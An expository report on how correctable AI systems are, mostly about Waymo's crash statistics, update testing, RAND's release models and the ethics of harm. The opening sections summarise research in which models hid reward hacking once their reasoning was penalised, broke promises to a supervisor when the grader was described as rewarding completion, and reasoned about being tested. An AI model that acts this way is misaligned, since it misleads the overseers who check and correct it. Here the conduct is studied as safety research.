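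In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased, because reinforcement learning can encourage hacking without any penalty on reasoning. Google analysed one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the case shows that a penalty can hide a fault but not how often this happens. Google gives the case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

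A model can also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. In ordinary training, a reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, since graders usually reward what developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore created cases where the grader and the developers wanted different things. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

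They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the course of training.

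This makes correction harder to verify. If a developer notices the broken promises and trains against them with a grader that rewards honesty, the late version would probably keep most of its promises wherever it had learned to expect that kind of grading. It might still break them where the grading is different or nobody is checking. The usual remedy for a fix that works only in some situations is to add more varied training examples, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model which correctly predicts the grader will do well on those too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring how training makes traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

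In the results on forgetting, reinforcement learning seems to preserve old abilities better than supervised training does, so a developer worried about regressions has good reason to use it. But continued reinforcement learning also increased o3's tendency to follow its grader.

These results don't mean that every correction of this kind is superficial. The o3 versions had none of the safety training that a released model would have, and the tests mostly involved coding. More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Successful correction should have this result, but a lower rate of detected cheating is convincing only if the tests would also catch cheating that a model doesn't mention.

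### What tests, gradual rollout and reversion can catch

Developers can reduce these risks with three measures, each of which helps with a different problem. They can run regression tests before releasing an update, release it to a few users first, and return to the earlier version if something goes wrong.

Regression tests run the new version on cases that the old version handled correctly. They are good at catching the return of known faults and the loss of abilities that someone thought to measure. They work best when developers compare the versions case by case, because an average would hide the 30 negative flips in the earlier example. They miss problems that nobody wrote a test for, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI. They can also miss behaviour that changes when a model is being tested. OpenAI researchers found that models increasingly reasoned about how people monitor or score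 them, which the researchers call metagaming, and warned that this reasoning may not stay visible. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

Gradual rollout exposes the update to real users and situations, so it can reveal faults that no tester imagined while limiting how many people they affect. But a small release, like Waymo's parking-lot test, can miss rare faults, and someone still has to recognise the faults that appear. The users in OpenAI's trial rated the flattering version well, so a larger trial that collected the same ratings would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

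Returning to an earlier version shortens the time a fault remains in use, even if no one has diagnosed the cause, but someone has to notice the fault first. It can't undo advice that people have already followed, and it is less useful if quality has declined gradually over many updates, because no single version is the obvious one to restore.

### The cost of a regression depends on who notices it

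In the cost-benefit test, the expected harm from regressions was p × R, the chance of a regression multiplied by the harm it would do across all copies. The research on forgetting shows that p depends partly on how the developer retrains the system. R depends on how many copies receive the fault and how long they keep it. Gradual rollout and reversion can reduce both the number of copies and the time, but only if someone notices the fault.

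The junction update for 3,000 cars, for example, had an expected loss of $100,000 because of a 30% chance of a $1 million regression. We assume here that its harms and benefits are spread evenly over 100 days.

Now suppose the developer gives the update to 300 cars for 20 days, then to the rest if nothing seems wrong. If a regression appears in the small group, the developer reverts the update and loses the benefit of the fix. The result depends on how likely the developer is to notice the regression during those 20 days.

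| Rollout | Expected harm prevented by the fix | Cost of the update | Expected harm from regressions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars at once, never reverted | $300,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| 300 cars first, 80% chance of noticing | $188,400 | $100,000 | $54,000 | +$34,400 |
| 300 cars first, 10% chance of noticing | $238,800 | $100,000 | $222,000 | −$83,200 |

Gradual rollout turns the update's loss into a modest gain if there is an 80% chance of noticing the regression, but it barely helps if the chance is 10%. The update breaks even at about 60%.

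Concealment also affects the benefit side of the test, which depends on h, the harm a correction prevents in each copy. Developers have to estimate h from what they can measure. In Google's run, they would have got a strongly positive estimate from the model's wording but a negative one from its solutions, because hacking had increased.

A developer can guard against this by keeping some measurements out of training. If a grader penalises broken promises in one set of tasks, the developer can check for them in other tasks whose results never affect the grader's scores. Those checks lose much of their value once the developer trains the model to pass them.

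## Measuring a system that keeps changing

An entry standard is of little use unless someone can show that a system meets it. For driverless cars, the most direct evidence is how often they crash in ordinary traffic. Collecting that evidence takes millions of miles of driving, and by the time a developer has it, the cars may be running different software.

### Proving that crashes are rare

A car that drives N miles without a serious crash may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If its true rate is r serious crashes per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So N miles without a serious crash show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

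RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing a match on those takes only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

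These are the shortest possible tests, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers, rather than about as safe, takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car's death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 500 years. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone, and recommended simulation, pilot schemes and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

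Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes 69 weeks, compared with 12.5 years for the 100-car fleet.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. About 3 of its cars had been in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The figure for average human drivers over the same distance would be about 58, so Waymo's was 95% lower. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, which is 82% lower. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

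The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. The resulting benchmark is 0.21 vehicles in serious-injury crashes per million miles and 3.77 in crashes with any injury.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its any-injury benchmark to account for them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark isn't adjusted for underreporting, so the adjustment can't explain the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes.

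The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how safely the cars handle closed freeway lanes. The benchmark also describes average drivers. In other research, Waymo compares its cars with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard, which is closer to Britain's careful and competent driver. But nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

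Robotaxis are newer than most cars and have better safety equipment, but vehicle age explains very little of the difference in injury claims between them and human-driven cars. In a study Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

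### The Insurance Institute's count

In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published a less favorable estimate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The study also excluded freeways.

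| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Most of the gap between 68% and Waymo's figures exists because the IIHS total includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

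Both analyses reach that figure, but they account for unreported crashes differently. Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that people don't report, while the IIHS researchers removed the Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. They read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the fact that a company owned the car. The IIHS injury-crash rates are about 60% lower than those in Waymo's analysis for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, so the percentage reduction hardly changes.

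This method depends heavily on judgement. The researchers counted 64 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06. But Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the incidents were worth reporting, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. They could have wrongly excluded many incidents without changing the conclusion.

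The Austin result is very weak evidence because it comes from only two crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

The San Francisco results are harder to interpret because Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, whereas the IIHS benchmark covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. The human injury-crash rate is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS benchmark and 6.71 in Waymo's. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference, and the rest probably comes mostly from which streets each benchmark covers. A regulator that required cars to be five times as safe as people, for example, would first have to decide which area to use and how to adjust for unreported crashes.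 On injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's cars would pass by the company's figures (90% fewer) but fail by the IIHS's (76% fewer).

Injury figures also favour robotaxis partly because the cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt however well they drive. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no one inside. Waymo replies that its cars have also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

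The institute could study only Waymo, because other companies publish few or no mileage figures and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month, location and type of operation. To judge each update, a regulator would also need the miles for each software version.

### If every update is a new driver

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software versions. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns that any software update, equipment change or new operating area can make past crash data less reliable for predicting future safety. The strictest response would be to treat each update as a new driver with no record.

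Under the rule of three, the new version would then need to drive about 14 million miles (3 ÷ 0.21) without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, that takes just under four weeks. The table applies the same test to other outcomes. For deaths, it uses the national rate on all roads.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week | Chance of passing at Waymo's recorded rate |
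|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days | 59% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3.3 days | 58% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14.3 million | 25 days | 85% |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 69 weeks | Not known |

One serious-injury crash wouldn't prove the new version was worse than people, but it would extend the test to about 23 million miles, or nearly six weeks.

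No version is likely to stay unchanged long enough to pass the test for deaths. Waymo's fleet received new software in mid-September 2025 and again in November, and Waymo (2023) wrote that one update could sometimes solve a challenge from a couple of weeks earlier. An alternative benchmark is the rate of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. In the IIHS data, that rate is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national death rate, partly because one death can involve several vehicles. Using it would cut the test to about 34 weeks, which is still much longer than the time between those two updates.

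These times also assume that the whole fleet switches to the new version at once. A gradual rollout slows the collection of evidence. If the developer starts with a tenth of the fleet, as a careful developer might, the new version drives only 400,000 miles a week, and the serious-injury test takes 36 weeks.

Equipment and places change too. Gizmodo's *Waymo Announces Its Next Generation of Robotaxis* reported that Waymo's Jaguars would keep the company's fifth-generation technology while newer vehicles used the sixth. Waymo opened its service to the public in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October (Waymo, 2026). If each combination of car, city and software needed its own record, few would ever have enough miles.

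### How much of the old record still counts

Waymo deliberately combines the miles driven by different software versions. It points out that dividing the miles into smaller groups makes each comparison less certain, and that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Waymo assesses the safety of new releases separately, applying twelve acceptance criteria before a safety-relevant update, a new operating area or a new type of vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

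The combined record gives some reassurance about recent versions. In March 2026 Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark over 170 million miles, which implies about three such crashes. After 100 million more miles, the total was still about three. Some recent crashes may be missing, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious. If there were no such crashes in those 100 million miles, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03 per million miles on the average rate, a seventh of the human benchmark.

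But a bad version can go unnoticed in a good average. Suppose one release was no safer than average human drivers and ran on the whole fleet for two weeks, or 8 million miles. It would have 1.7 serious-injury crashes on average, but there is a 19% chance that it would have none, in which case anyone looking only at serious injuries would notice nothing wrong.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that letting a new system inherit the old one's record can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better. Suppose a car's program fails on either 1 trip in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and both are equally likely. Fifty trips without a failure would almost rule out the worse rate, leaving an expected failure rate of about 1.5 per 1,000 trips. Now suppose an update would improve a bad program to 1 failure in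 100 trips and leave a good one alone. The remaining fault would be harder to detect, because a program that fails on 1 trip in 100 has a 61% chance of completing 50 trips without a failure. Passing the same test would therefore leave an expected failure rate of about 4.5 per 1,000 trips for the updated program.

In practice, developers can't be certain that an update is an improvement. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the worst case before any testing of the new system. If the old system's probability of failure is p, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new one's expected probability of failure could be as high as

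c × p + (1 − c)

If the old system failed on one trip in a million and the assessor was 99% confident that the update was no worse, the estimated failure rate would be about one trip in a hundred, because the remaining 1% allows for an update so bad that the car fails on every trip. A few test drives would rule that out, but they would do much less to rule out a modest increase in a rare kind of crash.

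Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, combined the old version's record with tests of the new version. They assumed the new version has a probability φ of being at least as safe as the old one, and that φ is the same however safe the old one is. If an assessor relied only on the old version's record, their confidence in the new version could not exceed φ, even if that record were unlimited and free of failures. Testing the new version can raise that confidence.

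Their formula applies to the serious-injury benchmark if each mile counts as a test and a good version almost never has such a crash. If φ is 50%, the new version needs about 14 million event-free miles to reach 95% confidence, so the old record barely reduces the miles needed. If φ is 80%, it needs 7.4 million, and if φ is 90%, it needs 3.6 million, or about six days of driving. If φ is 95%, it needs none. These figures are a best case because they assume an unlimited record without failures, which no real fleet has.

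The value of φ depends on the kind of update. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can intervene when the main system is about to fail. Barring design errors, the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. A hand-written rule that keeps a car out of a closed lane is fairly similar, although it could cause new problems if the car stops suddenly. Retraining can change behaviour anywhere, so it deserves less confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) questions whether data from earlier versions can support reliability claims for machine-learned components at all, because people can't explain well enough how those components work.

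A developer could support a high value of φ with its record of past updates, but by the rule of three, that record would again have to be long. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one update in 20 makes the car less safe, the developer would need about 60 updates in a row without a harmful one. At one update every two weeks, that would take more than two years. The developer would also need a way to tell whether each update was harmful.

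Old evidence is easier to reuse when the surroundings change but the software doesn't. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, where an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. They left software updates to future work.

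### Strict proof can slow the fixes

A stricter entry standard lengthens all these tests. The next table shows the effect of requiring each update to meet a stricter serious-injury standard without credit for the old version's record.

| Required standard | Event-free miles needed | Time with the whole fleet | Time with a tenth of the fleet | Chance of passing at Waymo's recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
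| As safe as human drivers | 14 million | 3.6 weeks | 36 weeks | 85% |
| Twice as safe | 29 million | 7 weeks | 71 weeks | 73% |
| Five times as safe | 71 million | 18 weeks | 3.4 years | 45% |
| Ten times as safe | 143 million | 36 weeks | 6.9 years | 21% |

At its recorded rate, Waymo's fleet is about nineteen times as safe as human drivers on this measure. Yet an update that left its safety unchanged would probably fail its first attempt at the test for being ten times as safe as human drivers.

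Long tests are a problem for anyone who wants stricter standards for AI systems because they are easy to correct. The standards also apply to the corrections, and the more proof each one needs, the longer the faulty version stays in use. Suppose a fault injures two people a week across the fleet, and the developer has a fix that works. If a regulator allows the fix in only a tenth of the cars until it passes the 36-week test, the other cars will injure about 65 people in the meantime unless the developer restricts their use.

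Developers would also have a reason to release fixes in batches, since one long test costs less than ten. Each update would then change more of the car's behaviour, making regressions more likely and their causes harder to find. Faults that developers already knew how to fix would remain in the cars until the next release.

A regulator could instead accept weaker statistical proof for updates than for the original approval. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 3.3 million miles without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show that an update matched human drivers. The whole fleet could drive that far in six days. But a version no safer than human drivers would pass half the time.

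Measuring the fault that the update is meant to fix would often be more useful. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin about 1.5 times a week. Under the rule of three, two weeks without a violation would show that the rate had fallen below that level, and 20 weeks would show that it had fallen by at least 90%, provided the cars were still meeting as many buses. The fleet's serious-injury rate couldn't show whether the update had worked, because the violations hadn't injured anyone.

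The developer would still need regression tests and a gradual rollout to find out what else the update had changed. During the rollout, it can watch for minor crashes, which would reveal a problem much sooner than serious ones. If a tenth of the fleet had the update for four weeks, a version that matched Waymo's safety record would be expected to have about one injury crash, and a version no safer than human drivers about six. The developer could stop the rollout long before it had enough miles to judge serious injuries. Watching minor crashes would not catch an update that left them unchanged but made rare, severe crashes more likely.

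## Lives lost while waiting

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, then during every month of further testing, people cause crashes that the cars would have avoided. In 2024, 39,345 people died on American roads, about 108 a day, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many more people would die if regulators kept driverless cars off the road until they were nearly perfect.

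### RAND's comparison

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the estimate. It compares annual road deaths in a future with driverless cars and a future without them. The user must supply the growth in travel and the rate at which human-driven cars become safer. For driverless cars, the user must also supply when they arrive, how quickly and widely people adopt them, how much they change the amount people travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether those already on the road can be upgraded. The model doesn't predict any of these, so the accuracy of its results depends on the accuracy of the user's assumptions.

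Using 500 sets of guesses, Kalra and Groves compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the main results. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives under nearly all conditions. In the long term, it saved more under all conditions, in many cases by more than half a million lives.

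RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with a pair of futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. These take 30 years instead of 40 to reach 80% of miles, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was a co-founder of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that this had no influence on the work.)

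### How much of the difference is learning?

Early release saves more lives in this comparison partly because people get the cars 20 years sooner, and partly because wide use helps developers improve them. A simplified version of RAND's two futures can separate these effects. It assumes that human drivers alone would cause about 54,000 deaths every year, a figure chosen to reproduce RAND's 580,000, and that adoption and safety both rise linearly.

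| Release | Improvement afterwards | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2040, 90% safer | None needed | 580,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer | 90% safer by 2035 | 1.13 million |
| 2020, 10% safer | 90% safer by 2040 | 1.10 million |
| 2020, 10% safer | None | 130,000 |

If developers could make the cars 90% safer by 2040 whether or not anyone was using them, early release would still save about 1.1 million lives. Learning five years faster would save only about 25,000 more. Roughly 95% of the advantage therefore comes from the extra 20 years of adoption.

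Improvement after release still matters, though, whatever causes it. Cars released early that stayed only 10% safer than human drivers would save far fewer lives by 2070 than nearly perfect cars released in 2040. To save as many, the early cars would have to be 45% safer throughout. The case for releasing cars that are barely safer than human drivers therefore depends on developers being able to improve them afterwards, so correctability also supports a lower bar for release in this way.

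RAND may also overstate the benefit of waiting in its pair of scenarios, because it assumes developers could build a nearly perfect car by 2040 without two decades of widespread use. If they needed until 2050, and people then adopted the cars at the same pace, waiting would save only about 260,000 lives by 2070.

### What happened after 2017

In 2020, nobody could buy the car that RAND had imagined, and driverless cars have instead reached the public mostly as taxis. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars in October. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year, or one in every 16,000 miles that Americans travel by road. A straight-line path to 80% of miles in 2060 would have reached 12% by 2026, nearly 2,000 times Waymo's share. If Waymo reaches its reported target of 20,000 cars and each drives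 as much as it does now, its share will still be only about 0.03%.

Safety has improved much faster than adoption. In RAND's scenario, the cars introduced early become 90% safer than human drivers in 2035, but Waymo already has 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark on city streets. Kalra and Groves thought large improvements might be difficult before deployment. Waymo did learn from public use, but it needed only a tiny share of the country's traffic to do so.

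Strict entry requirements account for little of the slow adoption of automated cars, because American federal law doesn't require the cars to pass a driving test. Looser requirements wouldn't necessarily have brought about RAND's early-release scenario either, because companies would still have had to build the cars, pay for them and prepare them for each city.

### The cost of pausing today's fleet

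By Waymo's figures, its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than average human drivers would have had, or one fewer per 4.9 million miles. At that rate, pausing a fleet that drives 208 million miles a year would result in about 42 more serious-injury crashes each year. In March, Waymo (2026) estimated that it was preventing one every eight days, or about 46 a year.

This estimate assumes that average human drivers would otherwise drive the same number of miles on the same streets, that the cars' past record holds for their current software, and that the human benchmark is accurate.

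The pause would cause far fewer than 42 deaths. At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about 2.5 people would die in 208 million miles of human driving, so even a fleet that never killed anyone would save only two or three lives a year.

A pause would lead to far more deaths if it delayed everything that followed. In the simplified version of RAND's early release scenario, delaying the whole path by one year adds about 39,000 deaths by 2070. The actual number would depend on how much of the lost time the industry could recover. A company that kept building cars during the pause might catch up within months, while one that ran out of money might never return. RAND's scenarios allow for some catching up, since cars released in 2040 spread faster than those released in 2020.

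A narrow restriction can do very little harm. Waymo's freeway suspension lasted from May until late July 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from a peak of 330,400 in April. If the freeway pause caused that entire fall and each lost ride was about four miles long, ten weeks of lost rides would come to 1.7 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo's cars would prevent about a third of one serious-injury crash on average.

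### Airbags

Airbags are a precedent for accepting a safety technology that sometimes kills. General Motors first sold cars with them in the early 1970s. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that airbag deployments had caused 320 deaths by 1 January 2009. They also cite NHTSA's estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. These figures give about 158 lives saved for each death, but that ratio is somewhat too high because the count of lives saved covers nearly nine more years.

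The deaths were concentrated among children and short adults sitting close to the airbag. Early airbags inflated with enough force to stop an adult man who wasn't wearing a seat belt, and that force could kill a smaller person, sometimes in a minor crash they would otherwise have survived. Manufacturers later made airbags less forceful, and American rules came to require systems that protect smaller occupants, for instance by adjusting how the airbag inflates or keeping it from inflating.

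These redesigns did not fix the airbags already in people's cars, so regulators had to tell parents to put children in the back seat, and they let some owners fit a switch to turn the airbag off. A developer that can update a whole fleet in twelve days has less excuse for leaving a similar danger in place. If society was right to accept airbags while engineers worked on the danger to children, it has at least as much reason to accept an equally beneficial technology whose faults are easier to correct.

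The airbag example doesn't show how large the benefit must be, however. Its ratio of 158 to 1 can't justify a car that is 10% safer than human drivers, because that car would be involved in nine deaths where human drivers would have been involved in ten.

### Who can measure the benefit, and who bears the risk?

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a lower total of deaths is necessary but not enough. They object, among other things, that a new fleet hasn't driven far enough to measure that total. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. A forecast based on minor crashes could also be badly wrong, because a faulty update or a power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once, whereas human drivers rarely all fail together.

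A serious problem with releasing cars when they are 10% safer is that a regulator couldn't get proof of the improvement until the cars were in very wide use. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, proving so small a reduction in deaths would take billions of miles. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. The problem is now less serious for Waymo, whose serious-injury record is large enough to show a benefit, but it still applies to deaths and to any company that is starting out.

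Koopman and Widen also object that a total doesn't show who gets hurt. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They cite a European Commission ethics report that recommends that no category of road user face more risk, even if the total falls. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives a similar example, a car that kills fewer people overall but more cyclists.

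Waymo's record shows no sign of such a transfer among the groups it reports. Compared with the human benchmark, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Koopman and Widen also describe a hypothetical fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often because it brakes unexpectedly. Waymo had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, a smaller reduction than for most other types. The published figures don't separate out road workers or schoolchildren, the people most exposed at closed lanes and stopped buses, so they can't rule out a greater risk to them.

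If cars are released early, while they still drive worse than people, today's road users also bear the danger so that developers can learn how to protect future ones. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, as a reason to worry about hurried development. This problem doesn't arise in RAND's scenarios, where the cars are already 10% safer than people on the first day, but it does arise for Kalra's "not quite there" bar.

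But waiting puts people at risk too. A regulator who delays a safer car to protect a few cyclists leaves other cyclists, pedestrians and passengers exposed to the greater danger of human drivers. Restricting the car where it endangers cyclists, or requiring the developer to fix that fault, protects those cyclists with much less harm to everyone else.

### Other ways to make roads safer

Supporters of driverless cars sometimes write as though nothing else could reduce road deaths. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) criticises executives, consultants and officials for this. In 2018, for example, Waymo's chief executive predicted that the technology would prevent 1.25 million deaths a year, roughly the world's total road deaths. To do that, it would have to work just as well in countries where many roads have no markings and drivers ignore the rules.

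Bailey and Erickson favour the Safe System approach, which treats human error as inevitable and designs roads so that errors kill fewer people. A roundabout, for instance, slows traffic and makes collisions less direct. They cite a Maryland study that found a 100% fall in fatal crashes where the state had installed roundabouts. They also cite a 40% fall in road deaths over ten years in Minnesota, which had adopted the approach. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because fatal crashes at any one junction are so rare that a few years without one can produce a 100% fall, and road deaths were also declining nationally before 2011. Still, the American death rate per mile fell by nearly two-thirds between 1976 and 2024, almost entirely without driverless cars.

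A city can build roundabouts and allow robotaxis at the same time. RAND's *The Road to Zero*, which Bailey and Erickson cite in their favour, combines safer road design and better trauma care with widespread automation. Private investors also pay for most of Waymo's work, so cancelling it wouldn't free up money for road building. Bailey and Erickson's stronger argument is that promises of driverless cars can distract politicians from cheaper measures that are ready now.

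Those measures would also reduce the harm from waiting. If better roads and enforcement cut human drivers' serious-injury crashes by 40%, while Waymo's rate stayed the same, pausing its fleet for a year would lead to about 24 extra crashes instead of 42. The same measures would probably help Waymo's cars too, but those cars already have few such crashes.

### The risk of a backlash

Kalra thinks the right bar for allowing self-driving cars is probably between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. If regulators allowed the cars as soon as they were slightly better than people, a crash could provoke a backlash that would "grind the industry to a halt" and lead to more deaths than a delay would.

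In the simplified RAND scenario, delaying adoption by two years would lead to about 77,000 more deaths by 2070, and a backlash that delayed it by ten years would lead to about 390,000. The two-year wait is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of such a backlash by more than about 20 percentage points, and nobody knows how to estimate that reduction with any confidence.

So far, backlashes have hurt individual companies more than the industry. Uber stopped testing on public roads for months after the 2018 death and later sold its driverless-car unit. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were dangerous and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's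 robotaxi business the next year. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and expanded.

These cases suggest that a company can reduce the risk of a backlash by being candid and correcting faults quickly, without waiting for a near-perfect safety record. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* makes a related argument against the complaint that research on the cars' ethics leads to deaths by delaying their introduction. If the public won't accept cars that behave in frightening ways, the cars may not save many lives unless researchers work on their behaviour.

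### Doing harm and allowing it

A death caused by a driverless car may seem worse than one the car would have prevented. Many people think doing harm is more serious than allowing it, so they wouldn't simply subtract the deaths prevented from the deaths caused. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of a rescuer driving to save five people. The rescuer may drive past one other person who needs help but may not run over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

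James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning and just watches. The second man seems no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction reply that both men act from the same terrible motive, which may hide a difference that matters in other cases.

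Even if Foot is right, the distinction doesn't fit a regulator well. Refusing to let a safer car on the road is closer to stopping a rescuer than to declining to help. Allowing the car isn't much like running someone over, either, since regulators already license human drivers knowing that some of them will kill people. Foot's rescuer also knows exactly who will die, while nobody knows that before a driverless car goes into use. If the car lowers the risk for every group of road users, each group has a reason to accept it. A group whose risk increased could reasonably object.

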